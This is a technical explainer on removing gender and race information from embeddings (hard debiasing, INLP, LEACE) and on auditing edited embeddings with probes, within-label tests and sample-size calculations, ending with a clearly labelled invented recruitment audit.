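About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. In unedited GloVe, the gender components of these words vary widely, and this noise partly masks the clear signal from the gendered words. Hard debiasing removes the noise but leaves the signal, which makes the person's gender easier to detect.

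Projecting every word avoids this problem, but "he" and "she" still differ in other directions. Projecting all words and then equalising makes the two words of a pair identical, which explains why the combination works best. The results have no error bars, so smaller differences, such as 0.091 against 0.103, could be due to chance. But the explanation for the increase under hard debiasing is convincing, and it applies to any text classifier that reads pronouns along with neutral words.

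### When race and sentiment are correlated

The association between gender and profession is fixed in the biographies, whereas the tweet experiment in *Null It Out* varied the association between race, inferred from dialect, and sentiment, inferred from emojis. The experiment kept both groups and both sentiments equally common overall and changed only the share of happy tweets written in African American English, reversing the proportions for sad tweets.

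| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, INLP | TPR gap, unedited | TPR gap, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

As the association grew stronger, INLP removed more of the gap but also lost more accuracy. The theorem on recovery within subgroups implies that some of this loss is unavoidable when the labels are correlated. More rounds of INLP can reduce the gap further but lower accuracy, so the user has to decide when to stop.

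In the 50% row, race does not predict sentiment, but the unedited classifier still has a gap of 0.19, which INLP lowered only to 0.16. The classifier may get the sentiment of some words or emojis wrong in one of the dialects, and hiding the dialect from the last layer does not correct those errors.

### Leaks through output probabilities

The outputs of a classifier trained on guarded vectors can reveal the attribute. Suppose the women in a dataset have the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the men have $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and all four are equally common. Both groups average $(0,0)$, so the vectors are linearly guarded.

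Suppose each of these points corresponds to a different profession. A softmax classifier scores each profession, exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities. If the score is the dot product of the embedding with the profession's point, a woman at $(1,1)$ gets scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0. Her probabilities are 0.78 for her own profession, 0.01 for the other women's profession and 0.10 for each of the men's. The probabilities of the two women's professions add up to 0.79 for every woman and 0.21 for every man. Adding two probabilities is linear, so a linear classifier trained on these probabilities can recover gender perfectly.

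The scores do not leak gender to a linear classifier, because they are linear functions of a guarded vector. Exponentiating the scores leaks gender because it creates new nonlinear features. Choosing the profession with the highest score is also nonlinear, so the predicted label can leak gender too.

Guardedness gives more protection when there are only two labels. The predicted label shows which side of a single boundary a vector lies on, and a second classifier that reads only this label can at most keep or flip it. The two classifiers together are therefore still a linear classifier of the embedding, which guardedness already restricts. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves this for a binary attribute and for classifiers whose probabilities are rounded to one of two fixed values.

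The paper also measured leakage on BERT vectors of biographies after R-LACE. For 15 random pairs of professions, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less about gender than the unedited vectors did. The researchers then trained classifiers specifically to reveal gender, using more labels whose meanings were learned in training. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. This is a worst case, since such labels need not resemble professions, and the experiment does not show how much an ordinary 28-profession classifier leaks. But the guarantee does not cover anyone who trains another model on the classifier's probabilities.

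### Do bias scores predict biased decisions?

Testing decisions for bias requires data labelled with both the task and the attribute. A WEAT score requires only lists of words, so it would be a useful shortcut if it predicted how biased a system's decisions are. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less biased, trained systems on them, and compared WEAT scores with the differences between groups in precision and recall (the true positive rate).

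In one study, the correlation between WEAT scores and bias in classifiers' decisions was not consistent across tasks and methods. For coreference resolution in English, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with biased errors when the system used word2vec, but none when it used fastText. For hate speech detection in English, the correlation with recall was positive when the researchers had edited the finished vectors and negative when they had edited the training text. In Spanish, there was no consistent relationship for bias against women or migrants.

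In this study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the training text or used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen words closer together or further apart. They did not test projection because it does not change clusters of neighbouring words, so they expected it to lower WEAT without affecting decisions. That expectation is too pessimistic for coreference, where hard debiasing considerably reduced the gap on sentences with "he" and "she" in experiments by Wang and by Dawkins.

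The correlation was weak partly because the analysis compared different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated it with word lists taken from the data used to test the systems. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but remained weak or absent for hate speech detection. Even where they were high, a good WEAT score did not rule out biased decisions, since a score of zero still corresponded to a difference of about 0.1 in the coreference system's F-score.

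In contextual models, how easily a probe can extract gender seems more informative than WEAT. When Orgad and colleagues compared four versions of their biographies model, a contextual form of WEAT gave all four similar scores, between 0.22 and 0.29, although the ease of extracting gender differed fivefold. Extractability also better predicted whether bias would return after retraining. But *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that extractability depends heavily on the data. When it was measured on a different dataset from the one used to test decisions, its correlation with bias in those decisions almost disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$).

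Comparisons between models are even less reliable. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias on the biographies benchmark, while a benchmark of stereotyped sentences correlated less strongly with it. The paper compared only five language models, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

Recent studies of large language models disagree on whether a model's own bias carries over to its behaviour. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for a model's own bias and for its behaviour on prompted tasks, and found that bias does carry over. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that the associations it studied do not reliably predict bias in decisions. It also notes that an edit can change a bias score without changing a system's behaviour.

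*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence that reducing a model's own bias can make its decisions fairer. The researchers asked three language models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, and changed the models' weights until "women" and "men" became similarly likely answers. They then used the models for decisions based on data about credit, employment and income. Fairness improved in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy, even though they had selected the final classifiers for accuracy alone.

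This result conflicts with that of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues less than it seems to. A change to a model can improve both its bias score and its decisions even if bias scores don't reliably predict the decisions of other models. Arzaghi and colleagues also retrained the model to balance its answers, so their success is only weak evidence of what deleting a direction from its vectors would do.

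### When debiasing does worse than nothing

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of edits that backfire. It uses UrbanCars, an image dataset in which a classifier has to distinguish city cars from country cars. In the training data, city cars usually appear against a city background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars in the countryside, next to something like a cow. A classifier can therefore use the background and the object as shortcuts.

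The researchers edited vectors from CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, and trained a linear classifier on the edited vectors. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which here is cars whose background and object both suggest the wrong answer.

| | Type of edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | – | 81.2% | 38.7% |
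| PRISM | Learned projection | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| RoboShot | Projection | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| PRISM-mini | Orthogonal projection | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| PRISM, told both shortcuts | Learned projection | 67.9% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini, told both shortcuts | Orthogonal projection | 76.6% | 21.0% |

The worst-group figures are all multiples of 1/62, so the group probably contains 62 images. With 62 images, the 38.7% figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is far too small to explain a drop to 11% or less.

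Mertia and colleagues identify two causes. All three methods use a language model to list features likely to mislead the classifier, then use text to find the corresponding directions. The language model can predict that cars and backgrounds go together, but it has no basis for predicting the objects, which the dataset's creators had pasted into the pictures. Specifying both shortcuts for PRISM and PRISM-mini improved their results, but they still did worse than no debiasing.

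The second proposed cause is that the directions for background and object overlap, with a cosine of 0.58. Deleting one leaves about 81% of the other's length, so the classifier can shift from one shortcut to the other. This is plausible when the edit misses a shortcut, but less so when both are known, because an orthogonal projection can delete the whole plane they span. The researchers also suggest that the edits remove information about the cars themselves. The drop in overall accuracy supports this, and a classifier with fewer useful features is likely to rely more on any shortcuts that remain.

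The result also depends on how the system makes decisions. Unedited CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of zero when it instead assigned each image to the class with the closest text description. PRISM raised this to 30.7% when given both shortcuts. As with LEACE, an edit that helps a fixed decision rule may stop helping once a classifier is trained on the edited vectors.

Projection can help on some image datasets. In BAR, actions such as climbing usually occur in a typical place. On the version of BAR where this shortcut is strongest, PRISM raised the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7%. PRISM-mini lowered it to 57.7% and RoboShot to 54.9%, even though BAR has only one shortcut.

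Mertia and colleagues' own method reached 81.2% on UrbanCars. It learns a linear map that moves apart very similar images from different classes and draws together dissimilar images of the same class, rather than deleting chosen directions. Of the similar pairs from different classes, 95% share a background or an object. The method needs no description of the shortcuts, but it does need class labels, so the resulting vectors are fitted to one task.

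## How to audit an edited embedding

An edited embedding can pass one test for gender and fail another, so an audit has to start by defining the purpose of the edit. The order of the remaining steps also matters, because an early mistake, such as testing on the wrong data, can make every later result look good.

### State the aim and the user

An auditor should first write down which aim the edit serves: equal closeness to words such as "he" and "she", hiding the attribute, or fairer decisions. The auditor should then identify who will receive the vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes an honest recipient, who trains a model for the permitted task, and an attacker, who already knows the attribute for some of the released examples and wants to infer it for the rest. In the paper's hospital case, the attacker could be a participating clinic that has records of its own patients. The auditor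 needs to know what kinds of model these recipients can train and whether they will also have the task label.

An audit that skips this step can report good results on irrelevant tests. For example, it might report a low WEAT score for a hiring system, although WEAT measures word associations rather than hiring decisions. It might also report that linear probes fail on vectors that anyone can feed into a neural network, which may recover information the probes miss.

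### Separate the data

The eraser, the probes and the final test each need their own examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* divided its X-rays into five parts by patient and held out one part at a time for testing. It used 80% of the remaining patients to fit the eraser and train the task models, and 20% to train the probes, reserving a tenth of each share for choosing settings. It divided by patient because a probe could otherwise recognise someone from its training data. For static embeddings, the auditor divides the words instead, and should keep forms such as "nurse" and "nurses" together.

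The most misleading shortcut is to test a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE. LEACE guarantees linear guardedness on those data, so a fully trained logistic regression gives every example the same score. AUROC counts ties as half, so the result is exactly 0.5, regardless of what the vectors reveal about other people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports this result for all 85 pairs of facial attributes and all four image models. On new people, linear attackers reached average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, and neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

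The small linear leak on new people comes from estimation error. If the eraser's fitting data contain $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions and a share $p$ in one group, the best linear score could reach an AUROC of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2\,n\,p(1-p)}}\right)$$

on new data, assuming normal distributions and a strong original signal. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples in two equal groups, this is 0.65. Real attackers do worse because they have to estimate the leftover direction from their own data.

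Splitting the eraser's fitting data in half, to train a probe on one half and test it on the other, does not give a valid audit. If the group means are equal over the whole set, any difference between them in one half must be cancelled by an opposite difference in the other, so the probe tends to rank the test half the wrong way round. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 is a sign of this mistake, not of unusually good erasure.

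Brain researchers face a similar problem when they remove the effects of head movement or age from scans. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* advises estimating the correction on the training data only. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* predicted sex from brain scans and found that fitting the correction within each training fold gave a better estimate of performance on new data than fitting it on all the data.

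### Refit the probes and use several kinds

A probe trained on the original vectors may depend on the direction that the edit deleted. Its accuracy then drops to chance even if other directions still encode the attribute, so the auditor has to retrain every probe on the edited vectors. If the old probe fails but the retrained one succeeds, the edited vectors still encode the attribute.

The new probes should include logistic regression, a tuned kernel classifier, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method, because earlier experiments found cases where one kind failed and another succeeded. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, explain why the strongest result is the one that counts. If $Z$ is the attribute and $X$ the vector, then

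$$I(Z;X) \;\ge\; H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid X).$$

Here $I$ is the information the vector carries about the attribute, $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute without the vector, and $H_q$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples. For two equally common genders, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If one probe has a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.1 bits about gender, and if another has 0.6 bits, they carry at least 0.4. Both results are lower bounds, so averaging them would understate the leak.

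Choosing the best probe automatically can also hide a leak. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used validation data to choose between logistic regression and a neural network, but the data contained too few rare cases to use the intended measure. On one image model's vectors, the selected probes averaged 0.648 within each diagnosis, while the neural network alone reached 0.731. Reporting each probe's results separately avoids this problem.

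### Check whether a probe has memorised its labels

A powerful probe may succeed by memorising training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, which gives each distinct word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

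They tested this on ELMo vectors with part-of-speech labels:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the vectors represent parts of speech in a form that is easy to extract. Similarly, a probe used in an audit could label sentences about nurses as female because it saw the word "nurse" with that label in training. High accuracy on both the real and the random labels would reveal this memorization.

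Control tasks are less useful for static embeddings. They assign each word a random label, so a probe tested on words it wasn't trained on scores at chance, however powerful it is. Its accuracy on the real task with new words already shows whether it generalises.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the vectors encoding it. Their objection is sound for someone who wants to hide an attribute, because if a probe can predict the gender of new people, a poor selectivity score does not make the leak harmless. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how much the vectors help to compress the labels. Its experiments suggest that this measure does not require tuning the probe's size.

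A more useful control for audits is to shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for hidden states at the same position in a model's reasoning, so the control probe can use the position but nothing else. For an edited embedding, an auditor would shuffle the gender labels among the nurses and, separately, among the engineers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shuffled its attackers' training labels this way to measure how high they could score by chance. For the X-rays, it counted an AUROC within diagnoses as leakage only if it was above 0.578, and for the larger set of face photographs, the threshold was 0.523.

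### Test within each task label

Probes on the whole dataset can miss conditional leakage, so the auditor should also give the attacker the task label and test the attacker among examples with the same label. AUROC compares pairs of examples, one from each group. If $\beta$ is the association between the attribute and the task label, at most a share $1-|\beta|$ of these pairs have the same label. For the X-rays, $\beta = 0.77$, so at most 23% of pairs have the same label, and a probe can separate those pairs well but still have a modest overall AUROC.

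When this failure occurs, the overall score is typically no higher than the label alone would give, but scores within labels are well above chance. An audit should report a separate result for each label, because an average can hide a leak that affects only one of them. Rare combinations, such as a chest tube without a collapsed lung, also make the results less precise.

### Test the decisions and look for damage

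If the aim is fairness, the auditor has to run the actual system with its usual threshold and measure the TPR gap before and after retraining the classifier. If the gap shrinks at first but returns after retraining, the new classifier is using other signals. The sign of the gap also matters, because an edit can turn a disadvantage for women into one for men, which the RMS gap doesn't show.

The edit may also have removed information that users need. To check, an auditor can use Pont and Garth's measure, the relative drop in a probe's advantage over a constant guess, on each property that should survive. If the targeted attribute and several unrelated properties all become harder to predict, the edit has probably damaged the vectors in general. The test should include both linear and neural task models, because LEACE can hide task information from linear models while leaving it available to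 neural ones.

Finally, the auditor should delete the same number of random directions from the original embedding and repeat all the tests, using several random draws. If a bias score improves as much as it did with the real edit, the improvement is not due to the choice of directions. This comparison is most informative for methods such as INLP that delete many directions. Deleting one random direction out of 768 usually changes very little, so a real edit that deletes only one direction can easily outperform the control.

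### When a null result means nothing

A probe may fail because the attribute is gone or because the test is too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) calculates how large a test has to be when only some texts contain a marker of the attribute, such as "he" or "she".

In tests of six language models on gender, race, religion and age, linear probes had an AUROC of 1.000 in all 24 cases when every sentence contained a marker. When only 30% of 300 sentences contained one, the scores for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

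Their formula assumes that the marked texts of each group form a normally distributed cluster, with the centres $s$ standard deviations apart. Unmarked texts lie halfway between, and all three clusters have the same spread. If a share $\alpha$ of texts is marked, the best possible AUROC is

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

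The three terms cover the possible pairs of one text from each group. If both texts are marked, their centres are $s$ apart. If only one is marked, they are $s/2$ apart. If neither is marked, ranking them is no better than chance.

For a test set of $n$ texts, half from each group, an AUROC obtained by pure guessing has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. To detect a leak with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, the true AUROC must exceed 0.5 by $1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49$ of these standard deviations. For small separations, Hai and Li derive a simple threshold for the share of marked texts:

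$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05 \times 2.49}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $s = 1$ and 400 test texts, the threshold is 25.5%, or 26.4% by the full formula. If only 10% of the texts are marked, the best possible AUROC is 0.527. Detecting an AUROC that low takes about 2,600 texts by the approximation, or 2,730 by the full formula. A test with 400 texts would usually miss it, so the correct conclusion from a null result would be that the test was too small.

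The approximation becomes much too optimistic for large separations. At $s = 8$ and $n = 400$, it gives 3.2%, but the full formula gives 7.5%. Hai and Li measured separations of about 8 to 40 on unedited vectors. A successful edit reduces the separation, so a test that was large enough before the edit may be too small afterwards.

$n$ counts only held-out test texts, marked and unmarked, not the texts used to train the probe. The formula also assumes the best possible probe. In simulations, trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the calculated share of marked texts to detect the signal half the time. An auditor who pools scores from cross-validation instead of using one held-out set needs about 1.96 times as many texts, or roughly 5,350 in the 10% example. Repeating the cross-validation on the same texts does not help. When Hai and Li treated five repetitions as independent, the false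 alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%.

Counting gender markers can also underestimate how many texts reveal gender. A probe trained only on sentences with these markers could tell unmarked sentences about male-dominated occupations from those about female-dominated ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87.

Hai and Li's advice against using nonlinear probes to make up for a weak test does not apply after LEACE, because the remaining differences between groups are mostly nonlinear. They based the advice on experiments with unedited vectors, whose groups have different means, and in most of those experiments nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones.

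### What each test can show

| Good result | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at chance on the eraser's fitting data | The eraser equalised the group means | Anything about new data |
| Linear probe at chance on new data | That type of probe finds little in a test of this size | That nonlinear probes fail |
| Several nonlinear probes at chance on new data | Similar attackers with similar data would probably fail | That every attacker would fail |
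| Attack no better than guessing from the task label | The attack gives no evidence of a leak beyond the label | That there is no leak within labels |
| Probes at chance within every task label | The vectors add little to what the label reveals | That the label does not reveal the attribute |
| Small TPR gap after retraining | This classifier recognises qualified people about equally often | That another classifier or threshold would do so |
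| Task scores unchanged | The tested information is still available | That untested information survives |
| Random deletion has less effect | The choice of directions matters | That they encode only the attribute |

### An invented audit

Suppose a recruitment company has embeddings of 20,000 CVs, half of them from women. All the applicants work in care or technical jobs, and 70% of the women and 30% of the men work in care. The company fits LEACE to 12,000 CVs, trains attackers on 4,000 and tests on the remaining 4,000. It wants to publish the vectors, use them in a linear classifier that sorts CVs by job, and let recruiters search them with short text queries.

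All the numbers below are invented. The figures for the linear job classifier follow from assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. The first seven rows are AUROCs, and the last two give the average change in a CV's cosine similarity to a query.

| Test | Unedited | LEACE | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, linear probe, fitting data | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Gender, linear probe, new CVs | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
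| Gender, neural network, new CVs | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Gender within each job, linear probe | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Gender within each job, neural network | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Job, linear classifier | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Job, neural network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Technical workers recognised, women / men | 67% / 92% | 90% / 71% | 67% / 92% |
| Query changed from "he" to "she" | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.040 |
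| Query changed from "John" to "Mary" | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.035 |

The edit passes the equal closeness test for pronouns but fails it for first names. Changing "he" to "she" in a query now makes almost no difference, but changing the first name still makes more than half the difference it originally did.

The edit does not hide gender well enough for the embeddings to be published. The score of 0.50 on the fitting data is not evidence of success, because the edit guarantees it. On new CVs, the linear probe scores 0.52, a small leak just above the 0.515 detection threshold for 4,000 texts. A neural network scores 0.81, well above the 0.70 possible from knowing only the job. Within each job, where knowing the job would give 0.50, even a linear probe scores 0.70. The edit is adequate only if the recipients use linear models and don't know the applicants' jobs.

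**Fair decisions.** The edit also fails this test. The TPR gap for technical workers went from −0.25, which disadvantaged women, to +0.19, which disadvantages men. LEACE equalised the average scores of women and men by moving women in both jobs towards the technical side and men towards the care side. This shift also explains most of the linear classifier's loss of accuracy, which the random deletion does not reproduce.
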